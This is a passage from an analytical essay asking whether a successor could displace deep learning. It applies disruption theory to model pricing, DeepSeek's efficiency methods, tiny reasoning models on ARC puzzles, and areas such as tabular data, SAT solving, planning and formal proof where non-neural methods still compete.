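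The experience of the large companies is the strongest evidence against the disruption reading. Microsoft's own researchers produced the breakthrough on telephone speech. In March 2013, less than six months after the ImageNet result, Google bought DNNresearch, a company with no products that Hinton had just formed with Krizhevsky and Sutskever. Researchers from IBM, Microsoft and Adobe entered the 2013 contest, and Google and Microsoft won the next two. Xerox and NEC lost their lead in a contest, but it would be hard to show that either lost a market as a result.

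Deep learning's rise therefore resembles that of the CT scanner more than that of the transistor. The method developed in universities and small applications, and established companies took most of the commercial benefit, partly because the inventors published their work. Krizhevsky and his colleagues even released the code that ran their network on graphics chips.

### What an observer could have known

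In 2005 a careful reader could have known that banks were using convolutional networks, that the networks held the record on MNIST, and that many academics disliked them. LeCun and his colleagues had also reported that LeNet-5 still improved with more training data. They expected the networks' advantage in speed and memory to grow with the size of the databases, because an SVM has to keep part of its training data for comparison. These were decent reasons to follow the method, but hardly enough to predict that it would take over speech, vision and translation within about a decade.

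The people who ignored neural networks in 2005 may also have made a sensible choice. Krizhevsky and his colleagues say that deep networks needed far more labeled data and "hugely more computation" than the 1980s could offer, and much of that was still missing twenty years later. A company that had put a hundred engineers on deep networks in 2005 might have spent several years waiting for fast enough chips and enough labeled photographs. Some companies hadn't ignored neural networks. Simard and his colleagues at Microsoft, for example, suggested using convolutional networks to read faxes and handwriting on tablet computers.

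By the end of 2009 the evidence was much better. Graves and Schmidhuber had won their contests, the Toronto group had its results on recognizing phones (the individual sounds of speech), researchers were training networks on graphics processors, and ImageNet had just appeared. An observer could reasonably have bet on speech. But even deep learning's supporters were partly wrong about why it would succeed. The usual explanation for the revival was pre-training, which AlexNet did without. Many researchers had concluded that a deep network couldn't learn from random starting weights, but it could with enough data and computation.

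Nobody seems to have counted how many equally neglected methods from those years failed. Researchers were also working on genetic programming, which breeds computer programs by mutation and selection, and on inductive logic programming, which learns logical rules from examples. Both had enthusiasts and some successful applications, but neither became dominant. People remember LeCun's rejected papers because of deep learning's success in 2012, and few people collect the rejections of methods that failed.

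A made-up calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that 5 of 100 neglected methods will eventually dominate their field, and that 80 percent of them first do well in a few niche contests, as do 20 percent of the others. Four future winners and 19 other methods would then have done well in such contests. Somebody who backed every method with a record like that of neural networks in 2009 would be right about 17 percent of the time. With one future winner in 100 instead of five, the figure drops to about 4 percent.

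A better test would have been to train networks and SVMs on increasingly large sets of photographs and compare how fast their errors fell. LeCun's group had done half of this in 1998 by training LeNet-5 on 15,000, 30,000 and 60,000 digits. The full test required a labeled photograph collection on the scale of ImageNet, which didn't exist in 2005.

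## Whether cheap models and developers short of compute open a way in from below

Banks bought neural check readers in the 1990s even though a clerk could read more of the checks, because a machine that handled half of them already saved money. A successor to deep learning could similarly enter from the low end if enough of today's language model customers had more capability than their work needs and would accept a weaker system for less money.

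### Two buyers and two models

Business strategy scholar Ron Adner worked out when customers start to think this way in *When Are Technologies Disruptive?* (2002). In his model, each buyer has a minimum performance requirement, and a product that falls short of it is useless to them. Above that minimum, each further gain is worth less to the buyer than the one before. Price therefore matters more as products improve, and eventually the buyer would rather save money than have the better product.

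As an invented example, suppose that a shop uses AI to sort customer emails and values a model at $3 × √score a month, where the score measures performance. A law firm uses AI to analyze contracts and values the same model at $10 × √score. The cheap model costs $1 a month and the best one costs $9. Each buyer picks the model with the larger value after paying for it:

| Buyer, and scores of the two models | Cheap model | Best model |
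|---|---|---|
| Shop, 16 and 36 | $12 − $1 = $11 | $18 − $9 = $9 |
| Law firm, 16 and 36 | $40 − $1 = $39 | $60 − $9 = $51 |
| Shop, 196 and 216 | $42 − $1 = $41 | $44 − $9 = $35 |
| Law firm, 196 and 216 | $140 − $1 = $139 | $147 − $9 = $138 |

The shop prefers the cheap model from the start, which gives its maker a low-end foothold. Both models then gain 180 points. The best one is still 20 points ahead, but the law firm now values that lead at only $7, less than the $8 difference in price, so it switches to the cheap model.

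This depends on the lead staying the same size in points. If the best model had kept its original 2.25-to-1 ratio to the cheap one, it would have reached 441 points. The law firm would then have gained $201 a month from it and stayed.

Adner also argued that buyers consider the total price as well as the price per unit of performance. The 5.25-inch disk drive fits this argument, since it cost four times as much per megabyte as the 8-inch drive but a third less in total. The challenger also has to improve at something the mainstream wants. A model that only got better at sorting emails would never win the law firm's business, however cheap it was.

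### Who has more than enough

Much of the work people give to large language models is probably closer to the shop's than to the law firm's. Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues, most of them at Nvidia, argued this in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025). An agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a job in many steps. Most of the steps are narrow and repetitive, such as choosing a tool or putting an answer into a fixed format. They called a model "small" if it runs fast enough for one user on an ordinary consumer device, which in 2025 usually meant fewer than 10 billion weights. They estimated that a model with 7 billion weights costs 10 to 30 times less to run than one with 70 to 175 billion.

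They then examined three open-source agents. They estimated that small models could reliably take over about 60 percent of the requests in MetaGPT, which writes software, 40 percent in Open Operator, which automates office tasks, and 70 percent in Cradle, which operates other programs through the screen. They based these estimates on how the agents work, without swapping in small models and counting the failures.

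Even if the estimates are right, the large model would keep most of the money. Suppose that all requests cost the same at first and that 60 percent of them move to a model that costs a twentieth as much. The bill falls to

0.4 + (0.6 ÷ 20) = 0.43

of what it was, and 93 percent of what remains still pays for the large model. Overshoot on most requests can therefore coexist with spending that goes almost entirely to the best models.

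Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, reported in its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* that companies moved to the newest models soon after release and seldom stayed on old ones to save money. In the previous year, 66 percent had upgraded with the same supplier and 11 percent had changed supplier. Menlo is a major investor in Anthropic, so it has an interest in this conclusion. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, similarly found that small open models were losing share of its traffic to larger ones, and that lower prices were associated with only slightly heavier use. Neither source would cover companies that run small models on their own machines, so both probably undercount customers who are satisfied with small models.

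Buyers seem satisfied with small models for sorting messages, pulling names and dates out of documents, writing short summaries and handling simple tool requests, but not for programming or long research tasks, where a better model finishes jobs that a worse one doesn't. As models improve, customers also keep coming up with harder jobs, which puts those customers back on the steep part of Adner's curve.

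### How fast the price falls

A low-end entrant needs to undercut the cheapest model that does the job. The price of such a model has been falling very quickly, though estimates of the rate differ.

The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz calculated in *LLMflation* (2024) that the price of a given level of model performance falls about tenfold a year. It based this on the cheapest model that could score 42 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, which cost $60 per million tokens (fragments of text) in November 2021 and $0.06 three years later. In March 2025, the research institute Epoch AI looked at several tests and performance levels and found declines of between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, in *The Price of Progress* (2025), estimated a decline of five to ten times a year.

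Over two years, a tenfold annual decline turns $10 into 10 cents, and a fiftyfold decline turns it into less than half a cent. The largest of Epoch's figures come from short periods and single tests, and a small model can be good at one test without being good at much else. Gundlach and Lynch's team measured the cost of running a whole test, which matters because reasoning models write far more text per answer, so a customer's bill can rise even as the price per token falls. A fivefold to tenfold annual decline is probably the safer estimate for planning.

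Models that run on cheap hardware also follow the frontier closely. In August 2025, Epoch estimated that the best model able to run on one top gaming graphics card matched the leading models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Someone content with last year's best model could soon run a comparable one at home.

Both trends create satisfied customers, but they make it harder for an entrant with a different method to compete. Sony sold its transistor radios to people who would otherwise have had no radio. An entrant at the low end of AI has to compete with last year's frontier model at a fraction of last year's price, and the models sold at the low end will be better again next year.

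### What DeepSeek did with fewer chips

DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund that had its own data center from about 2019. IMD describes DeepSeek as a laboratory under no pressure to make money from its models. American export rules kept Nvidia's best chips out of China, so DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia had made for the Chinese market by slowing the connections between chips. This makes DeepSeek a good case for testing whether a shortage of computing power pushes developers away from deep learning.

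DeepSeek instead made deep learning cheaper. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. In most layers, a small router picks 8 of 256 groups of weights, called experts, for each text fragment, and one further expert is always active. V3 has 671 billion weights in all but uses only 37 billion at a time. By the common estimate of training computation, learning from 14.8 trillion fragments took

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

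If the network had used all its weights for every token, training would have taken 18 times as many calculations. The actual total was only a third of the level at which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. DeepSeek made further savings by doing much of the arithmetic with less precise numbers and by training the model to predict more than one token ahead.

V3 also needs less memory. A transformer stores numbers for every earlier fragment so that attention can refer back to them, and in a long conversation these fill up the chips. V3 runs 128 attention operations side by side, each of which would normally store two lists of 128 numbers:

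2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per fragment in each layer.

V3 stores a compressed version of 576 numbers and reconstructs what it needs, which cuts the memory by a factor of 57.

In September 2025 DeepSeek released an experimental model, V3.2-Exp, that added sparse attention. A scoring step that takes little compute picks the 2,048 earlier tokens (fragments of text) that seem most relevant, and the more compute-heavy attention step processes only those, which is less than 2 percent of a 128,000-token text. DeepSeek cut its prices by more than half the same day.

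DeepSeek's famous $5.576 million training cost covers much less than people often assume. Its technical report calculates the figure by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, and states that this excludes earlier research and all the experiments with designs, methods and data. The figure also excludes salaries and the purchase of the chips. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek's servers had cost more than $1 billion. Few entrants of the kind Christensen described had that much equipment.

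IMD compares the $5.6 million with estimates of $63 million to over $100 million for training GPT-4. But GPT-4 was almost two years older, and training had since become cheaper for everyone. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, a competitor, wrote that DeepSeek had come close to American models 7 to 10 months older "for a good deal less cost", but denied that this changed the economics of the field. By his account, DeepSeek was somewhat cheaper and somewhat worse, which fits the description of a low-end product.

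The advantage was hard to keep because DeepSeek published its designs and gave away the weights. Within weeks the search company Perplexity had built the reasoning model R1 into its product. In July 2025 another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K2, which has V3's general design with more experts. Zhipu used DeepSeek's sparse attention in GLM-5 about five months after the method appeared. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models, and that August OpenAI released open models of its own, also built from experts. Rivals adopted DeepSeek's work quickly because they could fit it into networks they already knew how to train.

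### Three very small reasoning models

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), from the Singapore company Sapient, has 27 million weights, thousands of times fewer than V3. In June 2025 Sapient claimed that HRM solved 41 percent of the first version of the ARC puzzles, more than some well-known language models. Sapient described the design as inspired by the brain, with a slow module for planning and a fast one for working out details.

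ARC Prize, which organizes the ARC contest, ran its own tests of HRM. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports a score of 32 percent on hidden puzzles, still impressive for the model's size. HRM scored 2 percent on the harder second version of the benchmark, which ARC Prize didn't consider meaningful progress.

ARC Prize then removed or replaced one part at a time. When it replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size, the score came within about 5 points of the original without any tuning. A loop around the whole network, which feeds each answer back in for improvement, mattered far more. Going from one pass to two raised the score by 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled it.

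HRM also depends heavily on training on the puzzles it is tested on. It trains on each test puzzle's published examples, though not the answer. When ARC Prize trained it only on the 400 puzzles in the public test, it still scored 31 percent. HRM's input is a grid and a label that identifies the puzzle, so it must learn during training which rule goes with each label. It can't attempt a puzzle with a new label until someone retrains it.

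Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, simplified HRM into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has 7 million weights. One small network handles a question *x*, a current answer *y* and some working numbers *z*. It updates *z* six times, then uses the result to update *y*. It goes through this cycle three times, and the whole process can repeat up to 16 times. On very hard Sudoku puzzles it got 87 percent right, compared with 55 percent for HRM, and a version with four layers did worse than the one with two. Repetition makes up for the missing layers, since a pass through all three cycles is equivalent to

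3 cycles × 7 updates × 2 layers = 42 layers.

Jolicoeur-Martineau reported scores of 45 percent on the first ARC test and 8 percent on the second. ARC Prize trained its own copy of the model and got 40 percent and 6.2 percent.

Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, tested ARC Prize's copy in much the same way as ARC Prize had examined HRM. They found that the copy reached 40 percent by answering 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle and taking a vote, compared with 29.25 percent on a single attempt. It scored zero when the puzzle label was wrong or blank. Most of the repetition made little difference after training, since the first step already gave 38.25 percent and the last gave 40.5.

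These models are tiny, but using them on the ARC puzzles isn't especially cheap. ARC Prize's runs cost $1.48 a puzzle for HRM and $1.76 for TRM, because the price includes training on the puzzles. On the second ARC test, according to ARC Prize, TRM cost $2.10 a puzzle, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost $2.20 and solved 37.6 percent, six times TRM's score.

Cheap models lower the cost of entering the field. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) describes a Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) that trained for 48 hours on four H100 chips. Renting the chips for that long would cost a few hundred dollars, which many university groups can afford. After brief further training on the contest's own puzzles, the model solved 6.67 percent of the hidden puzzles in the second test. But The Decoder's *Tiny AI model outperforms o3‑mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro in ARC‑AGI benchmark* points out that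 TRM handles well-defined grid problems and isn't suited to open-ended text. In Adner's terms, it improves at something that most buyers of language models don't want.

### Pathway's BDH-CQ

The company Pathway removed the need to retrain for each puzzle. Its model, BDH-CQ, has 150 million weights, and Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026), in *BDH-CQ*, describe how it works in outline. It reads a puzzle's examples one after another and updates a memory:

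memory after example *t* = update(memory after example *t* − 1, example *t*)

Then it works on the question through repeated rounds, without writing out its reasoning as text:

workspace after round *r* + 1 = refine(workspace after round *r*, memory)

After a set number of rounds, it converts the workspace into an answer. Its weights stay fixed throughout, so it needs only the examples that come with a new puzzle. Pathway keeps the exact rules and the training recipe secret.

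BDH-CQ solved 118 of the 400 public puzzles in the first ARC test, or 29.5 percent, with two attempts allowed. Each puzzle took about 0.85 seconds on an H200 chip, which costs $0.0007 at $3 an hour. OpenAI's small model GPT-5.6 Luna, at its low setting, scored 34.2 percent at $0.04 per puzzle, 57 times as much. OpenAI then cut Luna's price by 80 percent on July 30, 2026, which lowered the ratio to about 11.

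Even a factor of 11 overstates Pathway's cost advantage, because the figure for BDH-CQ is the cost of renting a busy chip, while the figure for Luna is a retail price that has to cover idle chips, staff and profit. Engdahl and colleagues give a second cost for the standard setting, $0.00265 a puzzle with the same score of 118, which makes Luna only three times as expensive.

The speed of OpenAI's price cut suggests a way to judge any such advantage. If a newcomer's costs stay where they are while the price of equivalent deep learning keeps falling, then

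years of advantage = ln(cost ratio) ÷ ln(yearly fall in price).

An elevenfold advantage would disappear in about 18 months if competitors' prices fell fivefold a year, in a year if they fell tenfold, and in seven months if they fell fiftyfold. A threefold advantage would disappear in six months at the tenfold rate. Pathway would have to keep getting cheaper or better to keep its advantage.

The result has little independent confirmation. Remigiusz Kinas of Bielik AI and Richard Zhong of New York University ran the system without access to its weights and got the same score, but both are co-authors of the preprint. Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* also quotes Łukasz Kaiser, one of the transformer's inventors, who says he replicated the result himself, but Pathway has listed him among its investors. All these checks used puzzles that have been public since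 2019. A run by ARC Prize on hidden puzzles would be stronger evidence, since HRM scored 9 points lower on those than on public ones.

Pathway's own experiments show the limits of BDH-CQ. On new puzzles that the company's researchers made after training it, the model could extend a line to the edge of the grid or copy a shape to new places without error, but it was much worse at sorting. After seeing examples with two to four bars, it could sort five by height almost every time, but it sorted eight correctly in only 1 case out of 24. In a repeat of the eight-bar test, its score rose from 0 to 13 out of 24 when one example also had eight bars. A customer would want a rule learned from small cases to work on larger ones. The model could also move a pattern, and sometimes swap two of its colors, but it never managed both together in 72 attempts.

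Live Science reports that Pathway intends to build larger versions, with up to 600 billion weights, including a full language model. Engdahl and colleagues say early experiments at that scale follow "Transformer-like scaling laws" but publish no curves. If the slope is the same as a transformer's, BDH-CQ's advantage would at best stay fixed as the models grow. In *What Comes After Transformers?* (Lorica, 2026), Pathway's chief executive, Zuzanna Stamirowska, discusses models that a company could run on a single rack of its own servers, and AI on devices. Either could be a foothold, because some companies would accept a weaker model in return for control over it.

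The table compares the three models on the first ARC test:

| | HRM | TRM | BDH-CQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 27 million | 7 million | 150 million |
| Developers' own score | 41% | 45% | 29.5% |
| ARC Prize's result | 32% | 40% | – |
| Cost per puzzle | $1.48 | $1.76 | $0.0007 or $0.00265 |
| What a new puzzle requires | further training | further training | its examples only |

None of them is a successor to deep learning. HRM's two modules are small transformers, and *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) describes TRM's network as a stack of transformer blocks. Both learn by gradient descent. BDH-CQ is harder to classify because of the secrecy around it. Pathway's own term, "post-transformer", is reasonable, but BDH-CQ belongs to a family of designs called Dragon Hatchling, and the versions Pathway has published also learn by gradient descent.

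### What a low-end successor would have to be

The laboratories already sell small models, which is the main obstacle to an entry from below. Christensen's department store gave up paint and hardware because cosmetics earned more on the same floor. But a laboratory that has built a large model can train a small one to imitate it (distillation), with most of the research already paid for. It can then charge the shop one price and the law firm another. Adner and Zemsky (2005), in *Disruptive Technologies and the Emergence of Competition*, show that the threat of disruption depends partly on whether firms can charge different customers different prices. OpenAI has cut the price of Luna, so it doesn't appear to be retreating from the low end.

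A shortage of chips could change this. If a laboratory could earn more from every chip by using it to serve its largest model instead of a small one, it would have the same reason to leave the low end of the market that department stores had. Cheap models might then become scarce or stop improving, and an entrant whose method ran on ordinary processors would have room to grow. However, other deep learning companies could fill the same gap, as DeepSeek already does with its free models.

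An incumbent can also adopt the entrant's technology, and *Disruptive Timing* includes this response in its model of how the two compete. DeepSeek's rivals adopted its technology within months. They would take longer to learn a method that doesn't use gradient descent, which is the only advantage a true successor would have over DeepSeek.

Such a successor might start with the shop's emails. Suppose a company sold a system without a deep neural network that handled them a little worse than the cheapest language model, at a hundredth of the total cost. If language model prices kept falling five to ten times a year, that advantage would last two to three years even if the company's own costs never fell further. In that time the system would have to progress from sorting emails to drafting replies and then to reading contracts, without separate training for each new customer. To get that far,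 it would need to keep improving as its developers gave it more computation. The laboratories would also have to be unable to match its price by distilling another small model.

No product on sale comes close to being a low-cost successor to deep learning. Pathway's system costs less on at least one kind of puzzle, by Pathway's own figures, but it is still a neural network trained by gradient descent. If Pathway replaced gradient descent with a rule that changed each connection locally, and kept the low cost on ordinary text, it would have a real candidate.

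## Where methods other than neural networks still win

Pathway's cheap puzzle solver is still a neural network, but businesses already use several methods that are not. Lenders use boosted trees to judge loan applications, and chip designers use logic solvers to look for faults. Methods like these would be better candidates than a small transformer to succeed deep learning, provided they are gaining on neural networks and spreading to new kinds of work.

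### Tables of data

Boosted decision trees correct their own predictions in small steps:

new prediction = old prediction + step size × next tree's estimate of the remaining error.

Suppose a program starts by valuing every house at the average of $300,000, and one large house sold for $400,000. The first tree might show that houses with more than three bedrooms sell for $80,000 above average. With a step size of 0.1, the program raises its estimate for that house to $308,000, then fits the next tree to the errors that remain. People call these trees "gradient-boosted" because each step follows the slope of the error.

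In 2022 Léo Grinsztajn, Edouard Oyallon and Gaël Varoquaux found that trees still beat neural networks on typical tables of around 10,000 rows, partly because tables often contain abrupt jumps, such as a lending rule that changes at a certain income. A tree can capture a jump with one threshold, while a network tends to smooth it out. Trees also cope better with irrelevant columns.

TabPFN, a transformer for tables, avoids much of this by training on artificial data. Its developers generate a large collection of tables from random chains of cause and effect, and train the network to predict missing answers. A user then gives it a real table with answers for some rows, and it predicts the rest without any change to its weights. *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026), an outside study, reports that TabPFN takes a fraction of the time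 needed to tune and fit XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree program.

Noah Hollmann and colleagues published the second version of TabPFN in Nature in 2025. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), a report by the developer, Prior Labs, that version was the first model of its kind to beat tuned boosted trees on standard tests. But *TabArena* (June 2025) found that trees were still strong, that ordinary neural networks had caught up when they had more time and could combine several models, and that models like TabPFN excelled on smaller tables.

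The most thorough comparison since then, *Beyond IID* (2026), tested 11 models on 142 datasets. Models pretrained on other tables were clearly best on half of the datasets, matched the best rival on another fifth, and clearly lost on the remaining 42. A statistical analysis linked their weakness to tables with more than 100,000 rows and to "grouped" data, where a model has to make predictions for, say, a hospital that wasn't in its training data. Some of the researchers work for Prior Labs, which develops pretrained models of this kind, and this makes the unfavorable findings more credible.

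Prior Labs released another version in September 2026. The company's own paper, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), reports that the new model ranks first overall on the same benchmark but still trails on large tables, grouped data and predictions about later periods. Carefully tuned ordinary neural networks score highest in all three categories, so boosted trees no longer lead even where TabPFN loses.

Tree-based models still win on some real data. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), XGBoost scored 0.819 on one set of intensive-care records and 0.792 on another, compared with 0.792 and 0.759 for TabPFN-3. TabPFN-3 did better on the diabetes, heart disease and breast cancer datasets. Trees also remain attractive for very large tables, because above 128,000 rows TabPFN's computation grows with the square of the number of rows. But the trees' lead has shrunk quickly since 2022 and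 has mostly disappeared on small and medium tables.

### How a SAT solver learns from a dead end

A satisfiability (SAT) solver takes a list of conditions on true-or-false variables and looks for values that meet them all. Engineers use SAT solvers to check chips and software. Take four conditions, called clauses:

1. not B, or C
2. not A, or not C, or D
3. not C, or E
4. not D, or not E

The solver guesses that A is true, which doesn't yet determine any other variable. Next it guesses a value for X, a variable from another part of the problem. Then it guesses that B is true. Clause 1 now makes C true, clause 2 makes D true, and clause 3 makes E true, which violates clause 4.

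The solver traces the conflict backward. D and E can't both be true. E followed from C, and D followed from A and C, so A and C can't both be true. The solver records this as a new clause, "not A, or not C". It then jumps back to its guess about A, skipping X because X had nothing to do with the conflict. With A true, the new clause makes C false, and clause 1 makes B false. A simpler program that didn't record the new clause could reach the same dead end for every combination of unrelated guesses, or about a million times (2²⁰) with 20 unrelated variables between A and B.

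This is learning in a sense, but the solver learns only logical consequences of one problem, which don't normally help with the next. The learning is also exact. At the annual SAT Competition, a solver that reports that a problem has no solution must supply a proof that another program can check, and the organizers disqualify solvers that give wrong answers.

Solvers that learn from conflicts still lead in Boolean satisfiability (SAT). The University of Freiburg's *SAT Competition 2024 Medals* reports that the university's solver, Kissat, won all three gold medals in the main contest and that the runners-up descended from earlier Kissat versions. A Kissat variant also won in 2025, solving 327 of 400 problems, according to *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025). The 2026 winner combined Kissat with a tool that finds symmetries in the problem.

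More computing power doesn't help these solvers much. SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), from a research group that won one of the contests, gives these results:

| Contest, 2026 | Processor cores | Time limit per problem | Problems solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 1 | 5,000 seconds | 276 |
| Parallel | 32 | 1,000 seconds | 300 |
| Cloud | 800 | 200 seconds | 301 |

If the contests used the same problems, as the group's comparison implies, the cloud solver could use 32 times as much processor time as the main winner but solved only 25 more problems. Hard problems of this kind can take exponentially longer to solve as they grow, so a method that relies on searching for solutions gains far less from a giant data center than a language model does.

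Language models have also begun to rewrite the solvers themselves. In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents the code of five solvers from 2024 and had them rewrite it over 70 rounds. After each round, a cluster of 800 machines timed the new solver and checked its answers. Of the failed versions, 11 crashed on some problems, four gave invalid results and nine were much slower. The best version, which runs without a language model, solved 347 of the 2025 contest problems, compared with 334 for the official winner on the same machines. The agents had never seen those problems, though the researchers ran this comparison themselves.

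### Finding the best plan within a budget

Integer programming covers problems where the answer must be in whole units, such as how many trucks to send or which factories to open. Suppose a company has $10 million to spend and three projects to choose from. Project A costs $6 million and earns $9 million, B costs $5 million and earns $7 million, and C costs $5 million and earns $6 million.

A solver first pretends that the company can buy fractions of projects. The best plan is then all of A and four-fifths of B, which earns $14.6 million, so no real plan can earn more than that. Since B can't be split, the solver tries both possibilities:

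- Without B, the best plan with fractions earns $13.8 million. Real plans here earn whole millions, so at most $13 million.
- With B, the company can't afford A as well. It can afford C, and the two earn $13 million.

The solver can stop here, because it has a plan worth $13 million and a proof that no other plan is worth more. This method is called branch and bound.

Neural networks have mostly been used in this field to assist the older method. In 2020 a DeepMind team trained networks to choose which variable to split next and to guess some of the values, and left the rest of the search to SCIP, an existing solver. A good guess can save a lot of time, but the bounds still provide the proof. Because the networks work inside the older method, it makes little sense to ask whether its lead over them is growing.

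### Planners and weather models

A classical planner starts from a formal description of the situation, the possible actions and the goal. It searches through sequences of actions, and often decides which to follow by solving an easier problem in which nothing that becomes true ever stops being true. Suppose a truck in Paris has to take one package to London and another to Rome, and the only routes run through Paris. In the easier problem the truck is still in Paris after it reaches London, so the planner counts six actions (two loadings, two drives and two unloadings). The real plan takes seven because the truck has to drive back. The estimate is slightly low, but it is quick to compute and helps the planner choose which sequences to follow.

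Language models did badly at planning tasks for years. PlanBench, a set of tests that researchers at Arizona State University introduced in 2022, includes block-stacking puzzles with at most five blocks and solutions of at most 16 steps. Early models failed most of them. As late as July 2025, *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* compared nine language models with a standard planner and concluded that the models needed a planner to produce consistent results.

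Much harder tests now give a different result. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) created 360 new tasks in eight domains, including block puzzles with up to 477 blocks, and used a separate program to check every plan. They repeated the test with all the names replaced by random strings, which makes no difference to a planner. The best planner they tested, Scorpion Maidu, had won a section of the 2023 International Planning Competition.

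| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack | 23 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile | 21 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers | 31 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner | 30 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport | 33 | 30 | 34 |
| Total | 234 | 245 | 231 |

GPT-3.5 solved none of these tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 20, and GPT-5 solved 205. Gemini narrowly won on the total, but the results varied widely between domains. It did well where the same few actions repeat, and badly in Rovers, where vehicles have to divide up a set of errands. Using the better system in each domain would have solved 279 tasks, far more than either system solved alone.

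The classical planners had one processor core and up to half an hour for each task, and often finished within seconds. The language models needed large clusters of graphics chips and far more energy. Classical planners also keep a decisive lead when the plan must be the shortest possible, because a language model can't guarantee that. Their lead in finding any workable plan disappeared within about three years, but a factory that needs thousands of plans a day would still have good reason to use classical planners.

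Neural networks have advanced further in weather forecasting. The older method divides the atmosphere into a grid and uses the laws of physics to calculate how air, heat and moisture move between the cells. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GraphCast, a neural network trained on decades of past weather, beat the leading physics-based forecast on most measures. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which produced that forecast, began running its own neural model alongside the physics-based one in 2025. But the networks learned from records that combine observations with physics-based calculations, so their training still depended heavily on the older method.

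### A neural proposer and an exact checker

Finding a proof is usually much harder than checking one. Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 works. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, checks proofs and accepts one only if every step follows from earlier results by fixed rules.

An exact checker makes an unreliable proposer useful. If each independent attempt has a chance *p* of producing a correct proof, then

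chance of at least one correct proof in *n* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A system that finds a correct proof only once in a thousand attempts would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one in 3,000, and the proof checker Lean would identify it. Without a checker, somebody would have to read through thousands of wrong proofs.

AlphaProof's neural network suggests the next steps in a proof, a search program follows the promising ones, and the proof checker Lean rejects any that are invalid. The network then trains on the successful proofs. In 2024 AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which would have earned a person a silver medal.

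In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had worked on it with Anthropic's model Claude for about six weeks. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the formal proof runs to about 17 million lines. A day after its release, two organizations behind the proof checker Lean and its mathematical library certified both the proof and its statement of the problem. The statement had to be checked separately because a correct proof of the wrong theorem would also pass in Lean. The Clay Mathematics Institute hasn't decided whether to award its $1 million prize, and the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof.

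Lean was far less practical when people had to write everything themselves. The mathematician Floris van Doorn estimates in Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* that translating one page of a textbook proof takes days or even weeks. Language models have greatly reduced that work, and formal proof could now find paying customers outside mathematics. *Anthropic’s Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent* (Dina, 2026) describes a London startup that has raised $2.2 million for an AI tool to search for proofs that software obeys its safety rules. This looks like a new-market foothold, since most software has never had such a proof, but the market is still tiny.

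### Ndea and the search for programs

Program synthesis means searching for a program that fits a description or a set of examples. François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, left Google and founded Ndea with Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier. They plan to combine program synthesis with deep learning, according to The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI*.

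A neural network can help a program search by reducing the number of programs to check. If a program has six steps and each could be any of 50 operations, there are 50⁶, or about 16 billion, possible programs. A network that narrowed each step to five plausible operations would leave 5⁶, or 15,625, which is a millionth as many. The search would fail, however, if the network discarded a necessary operation.

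In a description copied by the job board Zero G Talent, Ndea compares program synthesis in 2025 to deep learning around 2012. The comparison is generous, because neural networks had already won several contests by 2012, while Ndea doesn't appear to have published any results. Ndea also acknowledges that every frontier laboratory is starting to explore program synthesis, but says most of them consider it only a small part of what they need. Chollet and Knoop consider it as important as deep learning.

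Language models have transformed program synthesis from outside the field. *Is Program Synthesis Soluble in Large Language Models*, a 2026 tutorial at POPL, a leading conference on programming languages, credits them with this change and describes decades of work in the field that often put guarantees of correctness ahead of scale. A language model can now write a long program from a loose description, which the older search methods could not do. The older methods keep an advantage where a program has to be provably correct, but a language model can also be used there with a checker.

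### Which of them is moving upward

Boosted trees, classical planners and physics-based weather models don't resemble Christensen's entrants. They are incumbents, and neural networks have been taking their work.

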